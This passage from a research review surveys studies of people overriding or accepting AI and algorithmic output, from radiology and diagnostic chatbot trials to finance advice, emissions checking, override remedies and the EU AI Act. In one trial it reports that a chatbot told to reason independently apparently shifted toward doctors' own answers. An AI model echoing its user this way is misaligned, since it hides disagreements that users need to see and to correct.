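| Novices, lung disease | 10% | 45% | 85% |
| Radiologists, chest X-rays | 10% | 50% | 84% |
| Other doctors, chest X-rays | 25% | 62% | 60% |
| Inexperienced readers, mammograms | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Very experienced readers, mammograms | 18% | 55% | 72% |

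Every group of doctors sometimes followed wrong advice and sometimes overrode correct advice. They followed wrong advice at a higher rate than they overrode correct advice, but a good AI gives correct advice much more often than wrong advice. In 1,000 cases with an AI that was right 95% of the time, the very experienced mammogram readers would correct about 23 of its 50 errors and wrongly override about 168 of its 950 correct outputs. So the same behaviour can seem too trusting in an experiment with a lot of wrong advice and too sceptical in a hospital with a very accurate system.

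These calculations assume that doctors would treat a better AI the same way. They would probably follow it more once they knew how good it was, which would mean fewer wrongful overrides but more wrongful acceptances. The figure for the novices is also imprecise, since only four people rejected correct advice. Experience seems to help mainly with wrong advice. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced readers caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced readers but dismissed only slightly fewer correct ones.

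The 227 radiologists made the two mistakes on different kinds of cases. When the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, radiologists who saw its output were more accurate than those who didn't, but less accurate than the AI alone, because they still doubted its output too much. When the AI was unsure, radiologists were more accurate without its output, because they counted a middling probability as extra evidence for something they had already noticed.

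Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to use AI output better, the AI should decide some cases alone and radiologists should decide most of the others without seeing its output. Even if missing a finding were extremely harmful, the best arrangement would involve a radiologist in only about half of the cases.

Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice did the most damage on X-rays where the problem was in a place doctors often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. These are the places where a doctor most needs a second opinion. Telling doctors to trust AI less would protect them from some wrong advice there, but would also make them more likely to dismiss the AI when it found something they had missed.

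## 2023 to 2026: Reviewers of language-model output

Overrides are harder to count when people review a chatbot's answers than when they review a classifier's readings of X-rays. The classifier gives the same output to everyone who opens the same scan, while a chatbot's answer depends on what the user asks and may contain a dozen separate claims. A doctor can accept the chatbot's diagnosis, ignore one of its reasons, and never find out that a better question would have produced a better answer. Many of these chatbots also outperform the people who check them, so reviewers have to be more selective about what they override for their overrides to help.

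### Doctors with a chatbot

The best-known early trial is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed next steps. The graders didn't know who had used GPT-4.

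The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers refined, scored 92%.

Wrongful overriding is one possible explanation for the gap between 92% and 76%, but there are others. Some doctors may have asked narrow questions and never received the answer that scored 92%. The scoring also gave points for writing out evidence, so a doctor who agreed with GPT-4's diagnosis could still lose points by being brief. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't measure why GPT-4's advantage disappeared, so it is only a hypothesis that doctors dismissed its correct suggestions.

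Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same cases and scoring with 70 doctors, but controlled how the doctors used the chatbot, a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors pasted in the whole case at the start. Others first answered alone, then pasted in the case and their answers, and received a summary of where they and the AI disagreed.

| | 2024 trial (medians) | 2025 trial (averages) |
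| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 87% or 90% (the preprint gives both) |

In the second trial, the doctors gained most of the benefit of GPT-4. The 75% comes from doctors who answered before consulting the AI, so some of their later improvement may just reflect looking at the case again. A second look can't explain the 85% in the group that consulted the AI first. The doctors in the first trial may therefore have lost much of the benefit because of how they used the chatbot, before it had given them a good answer to override. But the two trials were a year apart, and the doctors in the second were more used to these tools.

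The doctors who answered first and then saw the AI's opinion improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. Their scores stayed the same in the other 83. In some of those cases the first answer was presumably already good, and in others the doctor may have rejected a better one from the AI. The published scores don't separate the two.

This trial also revealed a problem that older algorithms didn't have. Everett and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers had influenced its analysis. A chatbot that shifts towards the doctor's opinion will disagree less often, which would lower the override rate but also give doctors fewer chances to correct their mistakes.

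Results from other trials vary. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage five patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Medical students, who had fewer correct opinions of their own to defend, gained much more from a language model in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*. Their leading diagnoses were correct 77.5% of the time with the model and 32.4% without it.

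Most of this evidence comes from written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. One exception is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by specialists who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't, so the researchers concluded that specialists weren't simply copying its assessments. This is some evidence against wrongful acceptance, but the result would be the same if specialists were ignoring good suggestions.

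GPT-4 is also an old model now, and the same habits of overriding would do more harm with a better one.

### Rejecting advice that is never wrong

In the 2015 experiments, people became less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found signs that confident people accept less advice over time even when none of it is wrong.

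Their preregistered experiment had 455 online participants in the final analysis. Each made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Every decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, read a recommendation with reasons written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and could then change their answer. The AI always recommended one of the good options, and nobody ever told participants whether they or the AI had been right.

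One group received advice from the AI on every task. The other group received none on two tasks, chosen at random from the third to the sixth, and saw only the message "No advice available." This group had read that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help. The researchers then compared how often each group switched to the recommended option in the last two tasks, where everyone received advice.

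| Participants | Switched, after constant advice | Switched, after some advice was withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The "experts" were the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, whatever their qualifications. Participants' actual accuracy made no statistically significant difference to how they responded to withheld advice, so self-rated expertise seems to have mattered more than actual skill. The difference in response between the two rows was significant, but the 5-point drop among everyone else was not significant by itself.

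Some of these refusals did no harm, because in the last two tasks the AI recommended the other good option to participants who had already chosen a good one. Wolczynski and colleagues therefore looked separately at self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong. With constant advice, the share who switched to the recommended option fell from 57% in the earlier tasks to 41% in the later ones. When the AI sometimes withheld advice, the share rose from 61% to 67%. Nearly all the refusals in this analysis were wrongful overrides, because the person kept a wrong answer after seeing a right one. The fall with constant advice was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the 26-point gap between the groups in the later tasks was.

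They attribute this to the effort of considering advice. Someone who feels sure of an answer and then sees a different recommendation has to decide whether to trust the AI or themselves. After doing this several times, they may find it easier to keep their first answer. Someone who feels unsure can save effort by following the AI, so they have less reason to tire of its advice.

This explanation competes with strict aversion because both predict that people will use an AI less over time. If errors put people off, a more accurate AI should keep its users, but if the effort of considering advice puts them off, confident users could gradually stop using even a perfect AI, and giving them fewer recommendations might help. Alert fatigue is similar, except that all the advice here was sound.

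Some of the evidence supports the effort explanation. Self-rated experts reported about 20% less mental burden when the AI sometimes withheld advice, while everyone else reported the same burden either way. Withholding advice also didn't make self-rated experts significantly more confident in the AI's recommendations. If it worked by making the AI seem more reliable, their confidence probably would have risen.

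But reduced burden statistically explained only about 2 of the 15 extra points of acceptance among self-rated experts. Participants also rated their burden after finishing the tasks, and those who had rejected a lot of advice may have remembered them as more tiring.

Participants may also have thought the AI made errors. In the group with constant advice, the AI recommended a different good option on two of the middle tasks, even to people who had already chosen well. Someone who knew their answer was good could easily have concluded that the AI was wrong. The other group saw fewer of these recommendations because the AI withheld its advice on two of the middle tasks instead. Wolczynski and colleagues found that self-rated experts who had experienced more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later. This is evidence against perceived errors as an explanation, but the study had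 so few self-rated experts that the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

The experiment also had no human adviser, and confident people might tire just as quickly of a colleague who commented on every decision.

### Errors that people notice and errors they miss

Language models can summarise a long document well but miscount the letters in a common word. Researchers call this uneven pattern of abilities a "jagged frontier". A mistake on an easy task might damage trust more than a mistake on a hard one, because it makes the system seem unpredictable.

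Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. They paid a randomly drawn price if their bid was at least that high, so the best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

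The last column below shows what the chance would be worth if the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen.

| Failures in ten | Average bid | Value at the observed success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors lowered the bids only slightly. Between the first row and the last, the value of using the tool fell by 20 cents, while the average bid fell by 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own ability. They may also have relied partly on their existing views of AI, which would be sensible after seeing only ten examples. The bids show no sign that people overreacted to errors. The experiment didn't offer a human alternative, so it can't show whether people would have abandoned the tool for someone worse.

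Participants bid an average of $0.23 after the tool failed on easy diagrams and $0.25 after it failed on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, which made it easy to spot the kind the tool got wrong. Reviewers at work see cases in no particular order and may not notice such a pattern.

People may not notice an error at all. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, but that the researchers had prepared themselves. Each person checked ten figures. The first three were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Four of the remaining seven were wrong.

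Starting with three errors had no meaningful effect on how often people later rejected correct figures or accepted wrong ones. This seems like weak evidence against strict aversion, because an error can't reduce people's trust if they don't notice it. Nobody told participants that the first three figures were wrong, and they judged only about two thirds of the later figures correctly, so many of them probably missed some of the early errors too. In 2015, by contrast, participants saw the true outcome after every forecast.

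How often participants caught an error depended on what they needed to know. They caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as mixed-up digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but people could tell only if they knew two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. In that case, 21% judged the table correctly and the other 79% wrongly overrode the AI. Lack of knowledge explains these overrides much better than dislike of algorithms does.

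People who were more sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong figures but rejected more correct ones. They were more accurate overall, though scepticism improves accuracy when most of the figures are wrong.

Participants who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong. Effort made people more accepting here, but in the finance experiment it seems to have made confident people less accepting. This may be because the easier choice was different in each experiment. The finance participants had already chosen an answer and could keep it, while people checking emissions figures could finish sooner by agreeing with the AI. If so, tired reviewers will tend to override the AI when they have already written their own answer and accept its draft when they start from it.

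### Professionals other than doctors

The finance, diagram and emissions experiments all used online participants, who weren't reviewing AI output as part of their jobs. None of them tested programmers, lawyers or professional forecasters. The best evidence from professionals for the effort explanation is a 2022 field study, cited by Wolczynski and colleagues, in which radiologists in two of three departments found AI results so demanding to deal with that they stopped using them.

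Whether this applies to other professions probably depends on how easily people can check an output. A programmer can often settle a disagreement with little thought by running the code to see whether it works. A lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot cites, but may need much longer to decide whether the chatbot's argument is sound. A forecaster may have to wait months for the answer and so has to choose between two opinions, much like the participants in the finance experiment.

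### Language models as reviewers

A company can also use one language model to check the output of another. The reviewing model can wrongly override or wrongly accept that output, as a person can. Since language models learn from human writing, they might reproduce people's attitudes to algorithms.

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested eight models from mid-2024. They first asked each model to rate, from 1 to 100, how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. All eight gave the human expert a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points.

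They then adapted the 2015 experiments. Each model received ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and had to bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm. One forecaster was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better forecaster in half of the trials, so a good reviewer would have bet on each about equally often. But the models favoured the algorithm. When the task was to predict whether offenders would reoffend, for example, they bet on it about 70% of the time. When the human was the better forecaster, the smaller models still bet on the algorithm in about 68% of trials, and the larger models in roughly a quarter.

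The models favoured humans in their ratings but algorithms in their bets, so asking a model whether it would be a fair reviewer would have given the wrong answer.

Bo and colleagues repeated these tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and got different results. On average, the newer models rated humans and algorithms about equally, although they rated the algorithm higher more often than not. They were also much better at betting on the stronger forecaster. They still seemed to favour algorithms slightly, but this was no longer quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The stated preference for humans disappeared in about 18 months, so current models may not behave like either group.

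Choosing between two forecasters also differs from reviewing an output. When Bo and colleagues labelled both forecasters as algorithms, the 2024 models showed no consistent preference for either. The same models gave lower trust ratings to an "LLM agent" than to an "algorithm", so they might have treated another language model's work differently from a statistical forecast. Researchers would need to test models on individual outputs with varied labels, as they have done with people, to find out whether one model wrongly overrides another.

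## 2016 to 2026: Attempts to reduce wrongful overrides

Researchers have mostly tested remedies meant to make people use algorithms more. They have less often tested whether a remedy helps people choose which outputs to override, although this matters more once an organisation has installed a system and its staff see every output.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

The best-known remedy is to let people change an algorithm's forecasts a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), a follow-up to their 2015 experiments, because they suspected that people reject imperfect algorithms partly because they can't do anything about the errors.

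Participants used nine facts about each of 20 American high school students to predict the student's percentile on a maths test. They could rely on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's, and they knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how much participants who chose the model could change its forecasts.

| What people could change | Chose the model, lab study | Chose the model, online study |
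| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Each forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |
| Each forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Each forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | not tested |

Giving people a little control over the forecasts worked about as well as giving them a lot. People who could change forecasts by up to 10 percentiles changed them by only 5 on average, and those who could change them by up to 2 changed them by 1.3.

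In a third study, 818 people made two rounds of forecasts and learned after the first how well they had done. In the second round, people who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the model alone (18.2). People who adjusted it freely were off by 20.3, and those who used only their own forecasts by 24.5. Participants picked their own method, so these groups may have differed in skill. But participants were randomly offered either limited or unlimited adjustment, and those offered the limited option made smaller errors.

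So this remedy raised accuracy as well as acceptance, mainly by stopping people from ignoring the model. We can estimate the gain by assuming that the errors from the third study apply to the lab shares in the table. If people can't change the model's forecasts, 32% use it and the average error across everyone is about 22.5 percentiles. If they can adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% use the model and the average error is about 19.5. Making everyone use the unadjusted model would reduce the error to 18.2.

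Letting people make small adjustments to forecasts seems to address their reluctance to give up their own judgement more than any dislike of algorithms. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people an algorithm's forecasts and others another person's. Allowing small adjustments raised the share choosing the algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the person's from 21% to 41%.

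A 2024 paper with the same main title, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, partly confirmed the effect but reported problems reproducing it. Letting people choose the model's training method also reduced aversion, but letting them change the model's inputs did not.

A reviewer can't slightly adjust a yes-or-no output. The closest equivalent is an allowance of overrides, like the 10 in 20 that some lab participants had. An allowance could help reviewers choose better which outputs to override, if they save their overrides for the cases they are surest about and their confidence is a good guide. The lab result doesn't establish this, because the participants with an allowance may have made smaller errors only because more of them chose to use the model.

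### When the alternative is full delegation

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) used the same maths-test task with 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students. Participants chose between the statistical model's recommendations and another person's, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could change it freely.

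People chose the model 66% of the time when they couldn't change its recommendations, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. Being able to change them also raised the average error from 17.4 percentiles to 18.0, but people who had this option were more confident in their predictions.

This is compatible with the 2016 results. In 2016, many people who couldn't adjust the model ignored it, so allowing adjustments led more of them to use a model that forecast better than they did. In the Swiss experiment, everyone received a recommendation before they could rely entirely on their own forecast, and people's changes made the recommendations worse. Whether an employer should allow overrides therefore depends on what staff would do otherwise. If they would refuse to use the system, allowing overrides can raise accuracy even when most of the overrides are bad.

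The participants were also poor at finding the worst recommendations. They changed 60% of the least accurate quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the rest. That is a selectivity of 60/64, or about 0.9, which is slightly worse than choosing at random. When they changed one of the worst, they also moved it by less (9.6 percentiles, against 11.3).

The participants probably had little chance of doing better, because they had the same nine facts as the model. If a student with an excellent profile did badly on the test, the model and the participant would both have predicted a high score. This fits Sele and Chugunova's finding that people were less likely to change very high or very low recommendations. Reviewers with information the model didn't have might do better.

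### Making algorithms more acceptable

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. On average, the remedies reduced it by 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, reducing it by 0.55 standard deviations. If responses are roughly normally distributed, a random person who received one of those changes would be more favourable to the algorithm than a random person who didn't about 65% of the time. For the average remedy, the figure is 56%.

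These figures measure aversion, not accuracy. The approaches that Capogrosso and colleagues consider promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Either could make people accept a bad algorithm as readily as a good one.

Other researchers have targeted the belief that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that this belief leads consumers to avoid algorithmic advice, and that pointing out an algorithm's ability to learn makes them more willing to use it. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports similar results from five studies with 1,167 people making financial or health decisions. People used an algorithm more when it had a "learning" label, and the label's effect grew once the advice became accurate enough.

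That last result is encouraging because people responded to accuracy as well as to the label. But the label has to be true. A hospital's diagnostic system may not change between updates, and a doctor who expects it to learn from last week's error will then trust it too much on the next similar case.

### What happens when people just override less

A remedy that makes people override less often, but no better at choosing which cases to override, prevents some wrongful overrides but adds wrongful acceptances. In the worked example at the start, the AI system is right on 90% of 1,000 cases. It disagrees with the reviewer on 260 cases; the AI is right on 180 of these and the reviewer on 80. Suppose a remedy halves each reviewer's overrides at random.

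| Reviewer | Wrongful overrides | AI errors corrected | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides half of all disagreements at random | 90, falling to 45 | 40, falling to 20 | 85%, rising to 87.5% |
| Overrides 60% of the 80 AI errors and 20% of the 180 correct AI answers in the disagreements | 36, falling to 18 | 48, falling to 24 | 91.2%, falling to 90.6% |

The first reviewer becomes more accurate but no better at recognising errors. If a missed error does three times as much harm as a wrongful override, the 20 extra missed errors outweigh the 45 wrongful overrides avoided. The second reviewer, who was already helping, now helps less. An organisation that tracks only its override rate would record the same success in both cases.

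### Showing track records

Some people override an algorithm because they don't know how accurate it is, or how accurate they are themselves. Only 32% of the 2016 lab participants chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. They knew that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, but not that people using their own forecasts would be off by about 24. Without that comparison, the model's error sounds bad. Participants preferred the more accurate computer when Bigman and Gray gave them both success rates.

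Showing both records should help reviewers override at a more sensible rate, but they can't tell from an overall success rate which outputs are wrong. A separate record for each kind of case helps them see where the AI is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of 800 ordinary cases and 70% of 200 unusual ones, while the reviewer is right on 80% of both. A reviewer who sees only the AI's overall success rate of 90% should accept everything. One who sees the breakdown can accept the AI's answers on ordinary cases and use their own judgement on unusual ones. If errors are independent, this corrects 48 AI errors and introduces 28, raising accuracy to 92%. The reviewer's selectivity is about 3.9, above the 2.25 needed, although their ability to judge individual cases hasn't changed.

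An organisation could also use such records to decide when to show a recommendation. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) derives a rule from data on decisions people made without help. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the system recommends against hiring a type of applicant when at least half of the past decisions to hire such applicants were mistakes. It recommends hiring them when at least half of the past rejections were mistakes, and otherwise gives no recommendation.

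This is a theoretical result, and it assumes that people are at least as likely to follow a recommendation when they would otherwise have made a mistake as when they would have been right. It also requires data on how rejected applicants would have performed, which employers rarely have. In the finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, withholding some advice did increase acceptance among self-rated experts, but the experimenters withheld it at random.

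### Feedback and explanations

Reviewers can't learn which outputs to distrust if they never find out which were wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together. Only 10 included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. The table gives the difference in performance, in standard deviations, between the pair and the better of the two alone. Positive numbers mean the pair did better.

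| | People got feedback | People got no feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All conditions | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Conditions with explanations of the AI's output | 0.30 | −0.31 |

Only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so something else about the 10 studies could explain the result. But this analysis measures accuracy, and the pattern makes sense, because an explanation shows what the AI relied on, but people need feedback to learn which explanations tend to accompany errors.

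Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which participants read short biographies along with an AI's recommendations and the keywords behind them. When the keywords were about gender ("he" or "she") instead of the task, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

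In research from 2015, feedback made people less willing to use a better model, but they had to choose before seeing the next cases, so they couldn't use what they had learned about where the model went wrong. A reviewer who decides case by case can use that knowledge. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on each trial, people learned to follow a better AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

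Feedback on a reviewer's own overrides would be more specific. A reviewer might learn each quarter that 48 of their 84 overrides had corrected an error and 36 had introduced one. This would address both overconfidence and the selective memory that Grove and Meehl complained about. The nearest evidence is a 2023 study by Kim and Tong, cited in *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention* (2026). In that study, feedback from patients whom doctors had turned away reduced biases in the doctors' admission decisions. The 2026 paper also cites research in which people who received information too often gave too much weight to the latest item, so a quarterly total may work better than a message after every mistake.

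### Written reasons and a supervisor's approval

Organisations often try to make careless overriding harder. Some prescribing systems stop doctors from continuing until they correct the prescription or justify the override. According to *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention*, earlier research found that such interruptions aren't very effective. A doctor who sees dozens of false alarms a week can learn to type the same few words as a justification each time.

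Requiring a supervisor's approval is a bigger obstacle to overrides. The child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County required it when a screener wanted to dismiss a call that the scoring system had flagged as high risk. Screeners didn't need approval to investigate a call scored as low risk, which is sensible if leaving a child in danger is much worse than an unnecessary investigation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners still overrode 34% of these flags, and 43% of those that appeared only because of a technical fault. If between a tenth and a quarter of the flags were faulty, the screeners' selectivity was about 1.3 or 1.4. But the study didn't test the approval rule, because the county introduced the rule and the score together and no comparison group could dismiss flagged calls freely. The screeners might have been just as selective without the rule.

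De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners also caught faulty scores because they could look up the underlying records and had experience making these decisions without a score. Keeping that access and practice seems more likely to improve selectivity than adding a signature, although nobody varied either in this study.

Requiring reasons or approval for an override improves the overrides that remain if it discourages bad ones more than good ones. This happens when reviewers drop the overrides they are least sure about and their confidence is a good guide to whether they are right. But a nervous reviewer may also drop good ones. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model decision-makers who treat a recommendation as a default they are reluctant to depart from, such as a judge who hesitates to overrule a high-risk score.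 Requiring reasons or approval adds to that reluctance, whether or not the recommendation is right.

### Recording a judgement first

Some organisations could ask reviewers to write down their own answer before they see the AI's. This is mainly a remedy for automation bias. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Staff see its assessment first, then click one button to confirm it or another to change it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time. We can't tell from that figure alone whether they agree too often, but people who never form their own opinion are unlikely to notice many errors.

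Recording a judgement first could also increase wrongful overrides, because people then have an answer to defend. In the 2016 lab study, people who made forecasts without seeing the model's forecast were 18.7 percentiles away from it on average, while people who saw it first and could adjust it freely ended up 8.2 away. To get that close, someone who started 18.7 percentiles away would have to move 56% of the way to the model's forecast, further than participants typically moved in the experiments by Logg and colleagues. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first did no better than those who consulted GPT-4 first.

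However, the practice also lets an organisation use first answers and known outcomes to calculate each reviewer's selectivity and find out whether any other remedy is working.

### Giving override power to reviewers with a good record

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 10% of bail judges do better than the algorithm when they override it. Letting only such people override would, in principle, remove many wrongful overrides while keeping the most useful corrections.

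Identifying them would take a lot of data. The selective reviewer in the worked example makes 84 overrides in 1,000 cases, and 57% of them are right. To have an 80% chance of showing that this is better than half, at the usual 5% significance level, an organisation would need about 380 overrides with known outcomes. At 1,000 cases a year, that would take four and a half years. By then, the organisation may have replaced the AI with a better one, and the reviewer may need to be more selective about overriding it.

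Acting sooner would reward some reviewers for being lucky. If 100 reviewers each make 20 overrides and each override has a 50% chance of being right, about six reviewers will get at least 14 right by chance. Experience or qualifications wouldn't be a good substitute for a record of overrides, since hardly any of the characteristics Angelova and colleagues examined predicted which judges were better. Bail courts also can't see how defendants detained by harsh overrides would have behaved if released, so they would need something like the researchers' comparison of judges with similar cases.

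Restricting overrides by type of case is easier because an organisation can combine all its reviewers' records. Ten reviewers together would produce 380 overrides in under six months. The car-parts retailer, for example, could let merchants override the tool only for products with growing sales, where their overrides had helped.

Forbidding overrides also raises objections of principle. A judge who can't depart from a recommendation isn't really responsible for the decision, and a defendant could reasonably object to having fewer chances of release than someone whose judge can override it. Accuracy doesn't measure everything officials should consider, such as mercy towards a young offender.

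Taking away the power to override might not remove discretion either. Lee and colleagues cite research by Brayne and Christin, who found that algorithmic tools in a police department and a criminal court tended to move discretion to less visible and less accountable parts of the work. An official who can't override a score might instead change the information that goes into it. And if the system develops a fault like the one in Allegheny County, fewer people will be able to correct it.

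A compromise is to let every reviewer object but send objections from reviewers without a good record to a colleague who has one. Someone could still reverse any output. This takes time, and the colleague would need to see the whole case, not just the objection.

### What EU law requires

European law limits how far an organisation can remove people's power to override a machine. Sele and Chugunova note that Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits leaving decisions with legal or similar effects entirely to a machine, though commentators disagree about how effective the prohibition is.

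Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output.

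The article doesn't mention wrongful overrides. Overseers who understand a system's capacities may be less likely to reject good outputs, but the article lists only over-reliance as a bias to watch for. An organisation could meet the duty to make overriding possible even if its overseers' overrides made decisions less accurate.

One provision makes wrongful overrides more likely. Where a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each independently rejects 10% of correct matches, together they will block 19%. The extra wrongful rejections may be worth accepting to avoid detaining the wrong person.

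These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.
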